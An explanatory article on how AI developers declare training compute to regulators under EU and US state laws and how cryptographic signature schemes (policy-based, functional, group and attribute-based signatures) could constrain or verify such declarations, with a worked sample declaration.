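# Cryptographic signatures on declarations of AI compute and training runs

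## Compute declarations and what a digital signature proves

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Researchers and regulators measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A compute declaration is a statement about how many operations went into a model, which chips performed them, or over what period. Developers make declarations to regulators, auditors and the public, and under some proposed international agreements states would make them to one another.

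A digital signature is a short string of data that the holder of a secret key computes from a document and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Signatures already protect software updates, payments and web traffic. A signature on a compute declaration would let a regulator confirm which key holder issued it and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Researchers have also proposed limiting who can sign a declaration and what a signed declaration can contain.

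### Who must declare compute, and to whom

Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training and because it correlates, imperfectly, with what the finished model can do. The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit duty to report it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Its provider must then notify the European Commission and do more to assess and reduce risks.

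The European Commission set out its reading of these duties in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider must give notice within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts, so the number in a notification may be a forecast. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that providers below the threshold have a lighter duty. They must keep technical documentation that covers compute, training time and energy use, and hand over relevant information on request.

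Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq lists safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data as the subjects of the requests, but not compute figures. A provider that gives a misleading answer to such a request risks a fine.

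In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The order was revoked in January 2025. Three states have since written 10^26 into their own laws, but for a different purpose. California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, uses that number to define a "frontier model" and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. A developer that deploys such a model must publish a transparency report that gives the developer's website, a contact channel, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, but the list of required contents does not include a compute figure.

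New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same 10^26 definition, according to the publisher IRMI. Large developers will file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held firms, ownership. Illinois's law is similar to those of the other two states and uses the same threshold, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Large developers there must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the state's audit duties begin a year later.

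State laws use compute as a threshold for reporting. A developer that publishes no frontier report in effect declares that it stayed under 10^26 operations, without giving anyone a number or calculation to examine. California's legislature noticed this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

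For now, regulators mostly cannot verify the compute figures that developers declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU regime, the former federal order and the voluntary British arrangement, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. California's statute doesn't provide one either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying compute workloads as one of the field's unsolved problems.

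### How a developer arrives at the figure

The Commission leaves the choice of method to the provider and describes two that are widely used. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak rate of one chip in operations per second, U is the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips achieve on average) and L is the duration in seconds. The architecture method starts from the model instead. For the common dense transformer, which uses every parameter to process every token of text, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

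An invented declaration shows the hardware method at work. Suppose a developer states that it trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 68 days at 40% utilisation. The Commission's own worked example puts the peak rate of an H100 at 989 × 10^12 operations per second, and 68 days are 5,875,200 seconds. So:

C = 16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 5,875,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The chip count and the total are realistic. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang quote the same two numbers from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Such a cluster performs about 5.6 × 10^23 operations a day and would cross the European threshold on the eighteenth day. It would stay below the American threshold even if every chip ran at its peak rate for the whole run.

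The European Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported value. For the sample declaration of 3.8 × 10^25, that allows anything from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25. The tolerance matters little this far above the threshold of 10^25, but it matters close to it. A provider that honestly estimates 8.0 × 10^24 and sends no notification may have actually used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

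Some of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps ten, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The total excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. Even if every chip had a perfect meter, someone would still have to judge which operations belong to which model.

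A regulator who doubts a declaration can compare the results of the two methods. If the sample model had 405 billion parameters, the architecture formula would give the same 3.8 × 10^25 for about 15.6 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues, who survey verification options without proposing a regime, judge this comparison highly feasible and write that a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. They also concede that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two and that the check cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas. In the sample case, a dishonest developer would only need to report 17 days instead of 68 and 3.9 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. Both methods would then give 9.5 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. Records from the cloud company that rented out the chips would be harder to fake, though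 they help less where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The basic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always has the same hash, and even a small edit, such as changing "68 days" to "17 days", produces an unrelated one. A good hash function is also collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, although such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than hashes. A person who holds only the hash can therefore recognise the original file later and reject any substitute.

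Checking one item against a single hash of a large collection means hashing the whole collection again. A Merkle tree avoids this. The owner hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one value remains, the Merkle root. To show that an item belongs to the collection, the owner reveals the item and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree below the root, and the checker recomputes the path up to the root. This takes three neighbouring hashes for eight items and only twenty for a million, and the other items stay private.

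A hash or a Merkle root can serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes data before anyone else sees them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have a developer publish one before training starts:

h = H( H(specification) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(initial weights) )

H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining strings end to end. Once h is public, the developer cannot secretly swap the dataset.

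A cryptographic commitment should be binding, so that its maker cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, so that nobody can read the data from it. A hash alone binds well but hides short or predictable data poorly. For example, a compute figure between 1.0 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25, given to two significant digits, has only 90 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to append a long random number to the data before hashing and keep that number secret until opening the commitment. Neither property ensures that the data is accurate, because a developer can commit to an invented training log as firmly as to a real one.

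A signature scheme adds an identifiable source. It consists of three procedures:

- Key generation produces a key pair: a secret key *sk*, which the signer guards, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have.
- Signing takes *sk* and a message *m* and returns a signature *σ*. In practice the signer usually hashes the message first, so a long report costs little more to sign than a short one.
- Verification takes *pk*, *m* and *σ* and returns "accept" or "reject".

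The security of the scheme depends on unforgeability, which cryptographers define through a game. An attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign as many messages of his choice as he likes. He wins if he produces a valid signature on any message that the signer did not sign for him. The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power wins with more than negligible probability. This definition is strict, since even a signature on a meaningless string counts as a win, but it covers only attackers who lack the secret key.

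A public key is a long number, and a regulator who receives one by email cannot tell whose it is. A certificate solves this problem with a statement such as "this public key belongs to the compliance office of company X until 31 December 2027", signed by an authority whose own public key the regulator already trusts. If a thief copies the secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate. An ordinary certificate identifies the holder of a key but does not limit what the holder may write.

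### What follows from a valid signature

Suppose the Commission receives the sample declaration with a signature, and verification returns "accept". This is good evidence that the developer's key signed the declaration and that nobody has altered the text since, but not that the text is true.

Because the signature scheme is unforgeable, a valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this message, and the certificate connects that key to the company. The signature is weaker evidence of which person signed, since an employee may share the key or an intruder may steal it. A valid signature also shows that the text is unaltered, because verification would have failed if anyone had changed 68 to 17 in transit.

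A valid signature does not show that the declaration is true. The signing procedure accepts any text, so if the developer signs both the honest declaration of 68 days and the false one of 17 days, both signatures will verify. Neither signing nor verification checks the text against chips, power meters or training logs. This limitation matters for compute declarations because the developer, who holds the signing key, also has the strongest reason to misstate the figure.

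The same limit applies to the channel providers must already use. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which gives filing instructions, notifications go through a platform called EU SEND, which ensures the "confidentiality, integrity, and authenticity" of what providers send. Integrity means that the text is unaltered, and authenticity means that it comes from the stated sender, so a provider can still send a false figure through the platform.

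Signatures on declarations are still useful. A company that has signed a figure will find it hard to claim later that the number was a draft or somebody else's work, which makes it easier to fine the company for misleading information. That deterrent depends on someone discovering the lie by other means. It is even weaker against the second kind of evasion that Erben and colleagues describe, in which a developer never reports a run, so there is no signature to check.

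Any improvement on the ordinary signature has to change either who signs or what they can sign. An authorised signer is a person, organisation or device whose signatures on declarations the recipient accepts. It could be the cloud platform that ran the job, or the chips themselves, instead of the developer. A signing policy is a rule that a computer can quickly test against the message and any supporting evidence, and it could restrict which messages a key can sign. How much either change achieves depends on what remains unchecked. A policy requiring the total to equal N × H × U × L would stop a developer from signing a total of 9.5 × 10^24 alongside a duration of 68 days, but it would allow the 17-day declaration because the arithmetic in that one is correct.

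## Policy-based signatures: keys that sign only permitted statements

*Policy-Based Signatures* (Bellare and Fuchsbauer, 2014) describes a scheme in which an authority issues each signing key for a particular policy, and the holder can make valid signatures only on messages that the policy allows. The motivating example is a company that wants an employee to be able to sign contracts with one supplier and nothing else, under the same public key as the rest of the staff, without revealing its internal rules to outsiders.

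The paper does not discuss AI, but its scheme also works for compute declarations. The authority could be a regulator or an auditor, the key holder could be a developer's compliance office, and the message would be the declaration.

### The four procedures and the policy checker

A policy-based signature scheme consists of four procedures:

- Setup produces public parameters *pp*, which the authority publishes, and a master secret key *msk*, which it keeps.
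- KeyGen takes *msk* and a policy *p* and returns a signing key *sk_p* for that policy.
- Sign takes *sk_p*, a message *m* and a witness *w* and returns a signature *σ*.
- Verify takes *pp*, *m* and *σ* and returns "accept" or "reject".

Unlike in an ordinary scheme, the signer cannot generate her own key pair, because nobody could then limit what the key signs. The authority also has to be independent of the party it restrains. Whoever holds *msk* can run KeyGen on a policy that allows everything, so a developer acting as its own authority could restrict its staff but still issue itself a key that signs any statement.

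The rules enter through a policy checker, an algorithm PC that takes a policy, a message and a witness and returns 1 or 0. The witness is whatever evidence the policy requires beyond the message. Policy *p* allows message *m* if some witness *w* exists for which

PC((p, m), w) = 1

Some policies, such as a requirement to name the developer, can be checked from the declaration alone and need no witness. A witness is needed if, for example, the declaration contains the hash of a job log and the policy requires the log's entries to add up to the declared total. The witness is then the log, and anyone who has it can hash it, add up the entries and compare both results with the declaration. Cryptographers call a checker of this sort an NP relation, which means that checking a given witness is quick even if finding one is hard. Bellare and Fuchsbauer's scheme covers every policy that such a checker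 can express.

### Unforgeability against people who hold keys

The usual definition of unforgeability covers only attackers who lack the secret key. A policy-based scheme has to withstand its own key holders, so Bellare and Fuchsbauer give the attacker more power. He receives the public parameters and may make three kinds of request, as often as he likes:

- He can have the game create a key for any policy he names. The key stays hidden from him at first.
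- He can have a hidden key sign a message of his choice.
- He can have a hidden key revealed to him.

At the end, the attacker outputs a message and a signature. He wins if the signature verifies, no revealed key allows the message, and no hidden key that allows the message has signed it for him. As before, the scheme is unforgeable if no realistic attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning.

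The definition also covers people who pool their keys, because the attacker can collect many revealed keys. Suppose one key allows declarations by company X about 2026 and another allows declarations by company Y about 2027. Two holders who combine these keys can sign whatever either key allows, but not a declaration by company X about 2027.

Under this basic definition, a policy allows a message if a witness *exists*, even if nobody can find it. This is a problem for compute declarations. Suppose the witness must include a cloud platform's signature on the job log. A valid platform signature exists as a string of bits for every possible log, including invented ones, although only the platform can compute it. The definition would therefore count declarations based on invented logs as allowed, and a scheme that let people sign them would not violate it.

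Bellare and Fuchsbauer close the gap with a stronger requirement, extractability, under which someone with a special trapdoor could recover from any valid signature both a policy for which the authority issued a key and a working witness. A signer who produced a valid signature must therefore have had the platform's signature. Nobody needs to hold the trapdoor in practice, because it is used only in the security proof.

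### A version with certificates

Such keys are easy to build from ordinary signatures. To issue a key, the authority generates a new key pair (*sk*, *pk*) and signs a certificate stating that *pk* may sign only messages that *p* allows. The holder signs *m* with *sk* and attaches *pk*, *p* and the certificate. The recipient verifies the certificate with the authority's public key and the signature with *pk*, then checks that *p* allows *m*.

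The scheme is unforgeable, but every signature reveals the policy, because the recipient needs it for the last step. If the policy requires a witness, the signer must reveal the witness too. For a compute declaration, the witness is more sensitive than the policy. From a job log, a competitor could learn when a developer trained, on how many chips, and how often the run failed.

Hiding the policy also has a drawback for compute declarations, because a reader wants to know which facts the policy tested. Knowing only that some policy of the authority allowed the text tells the reader little about those facts. Bellare and Fuchsbauer argue that an outsider needs to know only that the signer was entitled to sign, which is reasonable for a contract. An authority for compute declarations would probably publish its policies and use the scheme to protect the witnesses.

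### A version with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Bellare and Fuchsbauer use one to hide both the policy and the witness, and their simpler construction takes three steps:

1. To issue a key, the authority signs the policy itself with an ordinary signature scheme. The resulting signature *c*, together with *p*, is the holder's key.
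2. To sign *m*, the holder makes a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a policy *p*, the authority's signature *c* on *p*, and a witness *w* such that PC((p, m), w) = 1." The proof serves as the signature on *m*.
3. To verify, the recipient checks the proof against *m* and the authority's public key.

To sign a forbidden message, a holder would have to either prove a false statement, which the proof system makes infeasible, or forge the authority's signature on a more permissive policy. The recipient also cannot skip the policy check, because verifying the signature includes it. With certificates, the policy check is a separate last step, and a recipient who checks the signature against *pk* but skips that step would accept a forbidden message.

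This construction needs an especially strong type of proof, which allows extraction even after an attacker has seen many simulated proofs. A longer construction uses standard zero-knowledge proofs instead. The signer encrypts the policy, the authority's signature and the witness, proves that the encrypted values meet the conditions, and signs everything with a one-time key. Bellare and Fuchsbauer also prove that any policy-based signature scheme can be used to build encryption and the strong type of proof, so no design can avoid tools of that strength.

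### What the proofs cost

In 2014 general zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for policy-based signatures, and Bellare and Fuchsbauer call their own general constructions inefficient. They offer a faster scheme for policies written as equations over certain algebraic groups. Its simplest example is a key that signs only messages beginning with a fixed header, such as "Contract with company X". A cap on a declared total is an inequality, so it would need extra encoding. *Policy-based signatures* (Bellare and Fuchsbauer, 2014), the slides for their conference talk, lists practical schemes for specific policies as future work.

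Progress on the schemes themselves has been modest. In *Traceable Policy-Based Signatures and Instantiation from Lattices* (2020), Xu, Safavi-Naini and colleagues built a version from mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve, but judged it still impractical because of its large signatures. They also pointed out that the 2014 keys are not tied to an identity, so a holder can lend one without penalty.

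The underlying proofs have become much faster. A policy-based signature amounts to a proof that the signer holds something that an authority signed and that meets a rule, and digital identity systems now need proofs of the same form. Frigo and shelat (2024) can prove possession of a valid signature in ECDSA, a widely used ordinary scheme, in 60 milliseconds, and can complete a proof about a standard identity document in 1.2 seconds on a phone. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) describes a system for proving that a hidden credential satisfies a complex rule. A proof covering just under 2^15 (about 33,000) elementary arithmetic constraints takes 0.7 seconds. For simpler statements about a hidden value, *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) measured about 6 milliseconds to make a proof and 1 millisecond to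 check it.

None of these is a benchmark of a policy-based signature, and the 2014 construction requires stronger guarantees than some proof systems give. Still, they suggest that a policy with a few comparisons and multiplications would be practical for a document that a developer signs a few times a year. That conclusion does not extend to large witnesses. A log with one entry per chip per hour, for 16,384 chips over 68 days, has about 27 million entries. Even at one constraint per entry, the proof would be some 800 times larger than the one that took 0.7 seconds.

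### Keys that sign only the outputs of a function

Boyle, Goldwasser and Ivan independently developed a closely related idea in *Functional Signatures and Pseudorandom Functions*. In their scheme, the authority issues a key for a function *f*, and the holder can sign only outputs of *f*. In their example, a camera signs its photographs, and the owner gives an editing program a key for a function that adjusts colours or removes red eyes. The program can then sign a retouched photograph but not one made by merging two pictures.

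A rule that only accepts or rejects messages also fits this form. The authority chooses an *f* that returns the message unchanged if it passes the test and an error otherwise. Conversely, Bellare and Fuchsbauer treat a functional signature as a special case of their own scheme, in which *f* is the policy and the input that produced the message is the witness.

For a compute declaration, *f* could take the number of chips, their type, their utilisation and the duration, and output a finished text with the total already calculated, so the signer could not type in a total by hand. A more ambitious *f* would take the job log and output the sum of its entries. This alone does not restrict the total, because a log with a single invented entry can produce any total. The function has to reject logs that lack a signature from someone else, just as the editing program should accept only photographs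 that the camera signed. Even then, the gap described earlier remains, because a witness may exist that nobody can compute, and Bellare and Fuchsbauer note that Boyle and colleagues' definitions include no counterpart to extractability.

The simplest construction resembles the certificate version. The authority signs *f* together with a fresh public key, the holder signs the *input* with the matching secret key, and the recipient runs *f* on the input to check that it outputs the message. This needs only basic cryptography but reveals both the function and the input. Boyle and colleagues hide both by replacing the signature with a succinct zero-knowledge proof, whose length does not grow with the size of *f* or its input. A 27-million-entry log could then support a short signature, although producing it would still be slow. This requires a stronger assumption, of a type that no simple experiment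 could refute if it were false. They also show that short functional signatures would yield succinct proofs in general, and earlier work had found that standard proof techniques cannot derive such proofs from ordinary assumptions.

### A signing policy for the sample declaration

The sample developer used 16,384 H100 chips for 68 days and performed 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Suppose a regulator issues it a key under a policy with four rules. Write K for the capacity of the declared chips, which is the hardware formula without the utilisation factor:

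K = N × H × L

N, L and the total C are the developer's declared values, while the regulator fixes H at the peak rate of an H100. The key signs a declaration only if:

1. it contains the developer's name, a model identifier, the chip type, N, L and C, each in the required format;
2. the developer's name is that of the company to which the regulator issued the key;
3. C is no greater than K;
4. C is between 30% and 60% of K.

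The fourth rule implies the third, but they are separate because the third is a physical limit, while the fourth reflects the regulator's judgement of what utilisation is plausible. No rule needs a witness. The table applies the policy to five declarations, all with the correct company name and no missing fields.

| Declaration | Chips | Days | Declared total | Share of capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
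| Honest | 16,384 | 68 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 40% | Allowed |
| Total lowered | 16,384 | 68 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 9% | Refused by rule 4 |
| Duration lowered | 16,384 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 160% | Refused by rules 3 and 4 |
| Chips and total lowered | 3,872 | 68 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 40% | Allowed |
| Honest, but an inefficient run | 16,384 | 68 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 25% | Refused by rule 4 |

Under this policy, a developer that states its chips and duration truthfully cannot sign a total below about 2.9 × 10^25, which is well above the European threshold of 10^25. To get under the threshold while still declaring 68 days, it would also have to claim fewer than about 5,740 chips and hide more than 10,000. That is some progress, because a chip count, unlike a total alone, can be checked against invoices and delivery records.

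The policy still permits the fourth declaration. The developer divides the total and the chip count by about the same number, so utilisation stays at 40%. The cryptography works correctly, but the key signs a text that omits 12,512 chips and three quarters of the operations. If the regulator learns the true number of chips and writes it into the policy, the developer can still get a false declaration signed by stating 16 days instead of 68, because a total of 0.9 × 10^25 operations is then again 40% of capacity.

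The last row shows the opposite error. Large runs do sometimes go badly, and this policy would stop an honest developer from reporting one. The regulator could lower the minimum to 20%, but a developer with 16,384 chips could then claim a run of up to 35 days, instead of 23, and still declare less than 10^25.

### What a policy permits and what its issuer meant

*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, October 2026) presents a framework that names these errors. It starts from the observation that people hand over a secret for one purpose even though it can be used for much more. For example, a team gives its build server a key to sign releases of one product, but the key can also sign malware. A hospital gives an analytics firm a key to compute infection rates, but the key can also decrypt every patient record.

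For each purpose P, the admissible set A(P) contains the operations that the mechanism permits, and the intended use I(P) contains the operations that the issuer meant to permit. An operation in A(P) but outside I(P) is a false permit, and one in I(P) but outside A(P) is a false deny. A policy is sound if it has no false permits and complete if it has no false denies.

In the sample case, A(P) is the set of declarations that pass the four rules, and I(P) is the set of true declarations about the company's own training runs. The declaration of 3,872 chips is a false permit, and the honest report of a run at 25% utilisation is a false deny.

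Mittal and Thakkar then change what counts as breaking a scheme. In Bellare and Fuchsbauer's game, the attacker wins by signing a message that none of his keys' policies allow. In the new game, he wins by signing a message that the issuer of his keys never intended to allow. If A(P) and I(P) are the same set, the two games agree, and Mittal and Thakkar show that an unforgeable policy-based signature also passes their test. If the sets differ, an attacker who can find a false permit wins by asking for the key, signing the message as any holder would, and submitting it.

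Their example is the build server. The issuer wants the key to sign only well-formed releases of project X, but the policy language can only require that the file name begin with the project's prefix. An attacker can then give a malicious file a name with that prefix and sign it. The scheme remains unforgeable for its policy, because the policy allows the file, but it doesn't enforce the restriction the issuer wanted. Bellare and Fuchsbauer's security game cannot capture this failure because it takes the policy as given.

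The compute declaration fails in the same way but is harder to repair. A richer policy language could let the build team test a file's contents as well as its name. But the regulator's policy can test only the declaration, and a company that had actually used 3,872 chips would submit the same figures.

A third layer lies outside the mathematics because the formal set I(P) that the issuer writes down may not match what people wanted. A fifty-dollar payment to the right merchant may settle an invoice or be a bribe. A regulator that defines I(P) as "true statements about training compute" may want to know which models are dangerous, and no theorem connects the two. Mittal and Thakkar treat the match between I(P) and what people wanted as an assumption behind every result.

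### Confinement, mediation and accountability

A key's use can be limited in three ways, which Mittal and Thakkar call regimes. Under confinement, an operation outside the intended use is computationally infeasible. Under mediation, a trusted component blocks it. Under accountability, the holder can exceed the limit, but a record identifies her afterwards.

Policy-based signatures aim to restrict key holders to signing permitted statements. The holder of the sample key cannot make a valid signature on a total above capacity, even when she uses the key unsupervised on her own computer.

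Mediation comes in two forms. In the first, a tamper-resistant device holds an ordinary key, which can sign anything, and checks each declaration against the four rules before signing it. A thief who extracts the key can sign declarations that break the rules. In the second, the developer holds an ordinary key, and the regulator's server checks each declaration against the rules when it arrives. This protects the regulator as long as the server works correctly, but it doesn't protect a journalist or a foreign government that receives the same signed declaration and checks only the signature. Most limits on keys today take one of these two forms. For example, the certificates behind secure websites list permitted uses, but the keys themselves can sign anything, so the software that checks the signature has to enforce the list.

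Confinement makes forbidden signatures infeasible to produce, so an honest server will never receive one. This is a stronger guarantee than having the server refuse forbidden declarations, because people could still sign the declarations it refuses.

Mittal and Thakkar define accountability narrowly, as tracing a secret that someone has used more often than its issuer allowed. In electronic cash, for example, a coin keeps its owner anonymous unless she spends it twice, which reveals her account. An ordinary signature provides accountability in a looser sense, by making a declaration hard to disown.

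One secret can combine confinement, mediation and accountability. Mittal and Thakkar show this with a token that lets an assistant pay one invoice of up to $50 to one merchant within a week. The assistant can pass on a version limited to $20, and nobody can remove the new limit (confinement). The merchant checks the amount, the date and that it is the merchant named in the token (mediation). A second payment with the same token reveals the account that withdrew it (accountability).

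If the rules permit a false declaration, enforcing them in a different way does not prevent it. A tamper-resistant device with the four rules would sign the declaration of 3,872 chips, and a server with the same rules would accept it. Accountability would help only after an investigator had found the 12,512 undeclared chips.

### Whether this only moves the problem

A sceptic can object that the hard part is deciding which statements deserve a signature, and that a policy-based key doesn't do this. Mittal and Thakkar largely agree, since someone still has to write the policy and audit it against the intended use. They reply that the key changes what users have to trust. Instead of trusting a flag or a gatekeeper to enforce the limit every time, users trust that the policy matches the intention. The key enforces the policy as written, even where no monitor is present or an attacker has got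 past it, so a policy that doesn't match the intention means the wrong rule is enforced.

The confined key is a real gain for the build server, because an intruder may control the machine for weeks with nobody watching, and a team can write down and review the release rule in advance. It adds little to the four-rule compute policy. The regulator reads every declaration anyway and can test the rules itself in a fraction of a second, so an ordinary signature and a short script would catch the same lies. The confined key does add protection for recipients who do not run the script.

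The case for policy-based signatures is stronger when the policy depends on a secret witness, such as a job log that the developer refuses to hand over. A regulator's script cannot test that log, but a policy-based key can require it to match the declared total without revealing it. Whether the signed declaration deserves more trust than the developer's word depends on who produced the log. A developer that writes its own log can make it show 3,872 chips, whatever the true number.

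## Restricting who may sign: attributes, groups and joint approval

If only the developer signs its declaration, nobody outside the company has vouched for it. A regulator could therefore accept the sample declaration of 3.8 × 10^25 operations only with a second signature from "a licensed auditor not employed by the developer". Several cryptographic methods can enforce such a rule. They differ in what the signature reveals about the auditor and in who can identify her afterwards.

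### Named certificates

The simplest method uses an ordinary certificate that also states the auditor's licence. The licensing body issues it after she proves her identity. She signs the declaration and attaches the certificate. The regulator verifies her signature and the licensing body's signature on the certificate, then checks her name against the developer's staff list.

Anyone who receives the declaration can see who signed it, so no special authority is needed to trace the signer. If the auditor loses her licence or her key, the licensing body adds her certificate to a public revocation list, which recipients check before they accept a signature.

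This is probably enough for most compute declarations, since an auditor who puts her name to a figure has a reputation to lose. Anonymity is useful in narrower cases, such as when an employee wants to report an undeclared training run or a state doesn't want a rival to know which inspectors to bribe.

### Group signatures

A group signature shows that some member of a fixed group signed, but not which one. The group manager, here the licensing body, gives each auditor her own secret key and publishes one public key for the whole group. To sign, an auditor encrypts her identity so that only an "opener" can decrypt it. She then proves in zero knowledge that she belongs to the group and that the encrypted identity is hers. If the declaration turns out to be false, the opener decrypts the identity.

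The opener can be the group manager or a separate trusted party, as Xu and colleagues note. A separate opener is safer for a whistleblower, because the body that admits members cannot identify her on its own. Xu and colleagues also list earlier attempts to limit the opener's power, such as using a different tracing key for each user or each message.

The manager must set up the group before anyone can sign for it. "Licensed auditors" is an easy group to create, but "licensed auditors not employed by company X" requires a separate group for every developer and an update whenever an auditor changes jobs. Ring signatures are a related scheme in which the signer picks the list of possible signers herself, and nobody can open the signature to identify her. But she needs to know the public key of everyone on the list.

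### Attribute-based signatures

An attribute-based signature replaces the list of people with a rule about their attributes. *Attribute-Based Signatures*, by Maji, Prabhakaran and Rosulek, gives the example of a finance manager who wants to leak company records to a newspaper and prove that she had access to them. The people with access are the internal auditors and one project's finance managers in three cities. She doesn't know who they all are, and nobody has set them up as a group.

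As in a policy-based scheme, an authority with a master key issues the signing keys, but each key is tied to a person's attributes instead of a policy. The signer chooses a rule that her attributes satisfy and signs the message under it. The recipient checks the signature against both the message and the rule.

The recipient learns that a single person whose attributes satisfy the rule signed the message. If signers could pool their attributes, a licensed auditor on the developer's payroll and an unlicensed outsider could together satisfy a rule that neither meets alone. To prevent this, the authority can pick a random tag for each person and sign each of her attributes together with that tag. The signer then proves that she holds enough signed attributes with the same tag, without revealing the attributes or the tag.

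Many schemes write the rule as a matrix with one row per attribute. Take the rule "licensed auditor AND (appointed by the regulator OR appointed by the treaty body)":

| Attribute | Row |
|---|---|
| Licensed auditor | (1, 1) |
| Appointed by the regulator | (0, −1) |
| Appointed by the treaty body | (0, −1) |

A signer satisfies the rule if she can multiply the rows for her attributes by numbers of her choice and add the results to get (1, 0). A licence, with row (1, 1), and either appointment, with row (0, −1), are enough, since (1, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, 0). Two appointments without a licence are not enough, because their rows can only produce multiples of (0, −1).

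Rules of this form can express AND, OR and "at least k of these", but not NOT, because an additional attribute can never disqualify anyone. They therefore cannot require that a signer is not employed by the developer. *Efficient Attribute-Based Signatures for Non-monotone Predicates in the Standard Model* (Okamoto and Takashima, 2011) presented the first scheme that allows NOT. Its example is an anonymous reviewer who proves that she does not belong to the university department under review. Attributes fall into categories such as "employer", each holding one value, so a key with the entry "employer: firm Y" satisfies the condition "employer is not the developer". An auditor who works for firm Y but also consults for the developer one day a week would therefore pass, unless the authority records second jobs in a separate category.

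A single office is unlikely to know both what licence an auditor holds and who employs her. Okamoto and Takashima extend their scheme to several authorities, each issuing the part of the key for its own category of attributes. The authorities need not trust or even know of one another, but a central trustee must still set up the system. *Decentralized Attribute-Based Signatures*, also by Okamoto and Takashima, removes the need for a trustee, which would suit treaty partners that cannot agree on one.

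Chen, Meng and colleagues say in *FABS* that inefficiency has limited the deployment of attribute-based signatures, and they present what they describe as the first implementation for matrix rules. With 100 attributes, their scheme takes 0.26 seconds to sign and 0.21 seconds to verify, compared with 11.28 and 61.7 seconds for an earlier design. It does not support NOT, so a regulator using it would have to replace "not employed by company X" with a positive attribute, "independent of company X". An authority would issue a separate attribute for each developer and withdraw it when the auditor's job changed.

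Accountability is a bigger problem for compute declarations. In Maji and colleagues' scheme, nobody can trace the signer, not even the authority that issued her key. If an auditor signs a false declaration, the regulator knows only that some qualified auditor signed it. Later schemes add a tracing authority, which weakens anonymity.

The signer also chooses the rule. As Bellare and Fuchsbauer point out, a valid signature under the rule "CEO or intern" shows that an intern could have signed, but not that an intern was entitled to. The regulator would therefore have to publish the exact rule it requires, such as "licensed auditor", and reject a signature made under a looser one, such as "licensed auditor or employee of company X".

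### Policy-compliant signatures

Whether an auditor is independent depends on whom she audits. *Policy-Compliant Signatures*, by Badertscher, Matt and Waldner, describes a scheme whose rule covers both the signer and the recipient. The scheme is intended for payments and secret messages, but it could also fit an audit, where the auditor signs a report and the developer receives it. An authority could set the rule "the signer holds an audit licence, and the two parties belong to different corporate groups", then issue each participant a key pair based on that participant's attributes.

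The developer's public key contains the developer's attributes in encrypted form. The auditor's secret key includes a special decryption key that reveals only whether the two of them satisfy the rule. If they do, the auditor signs the report and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the decryption gave this result. An auditor and a developer whose attributes break the rule cannot make a valid signature, even if they collude.

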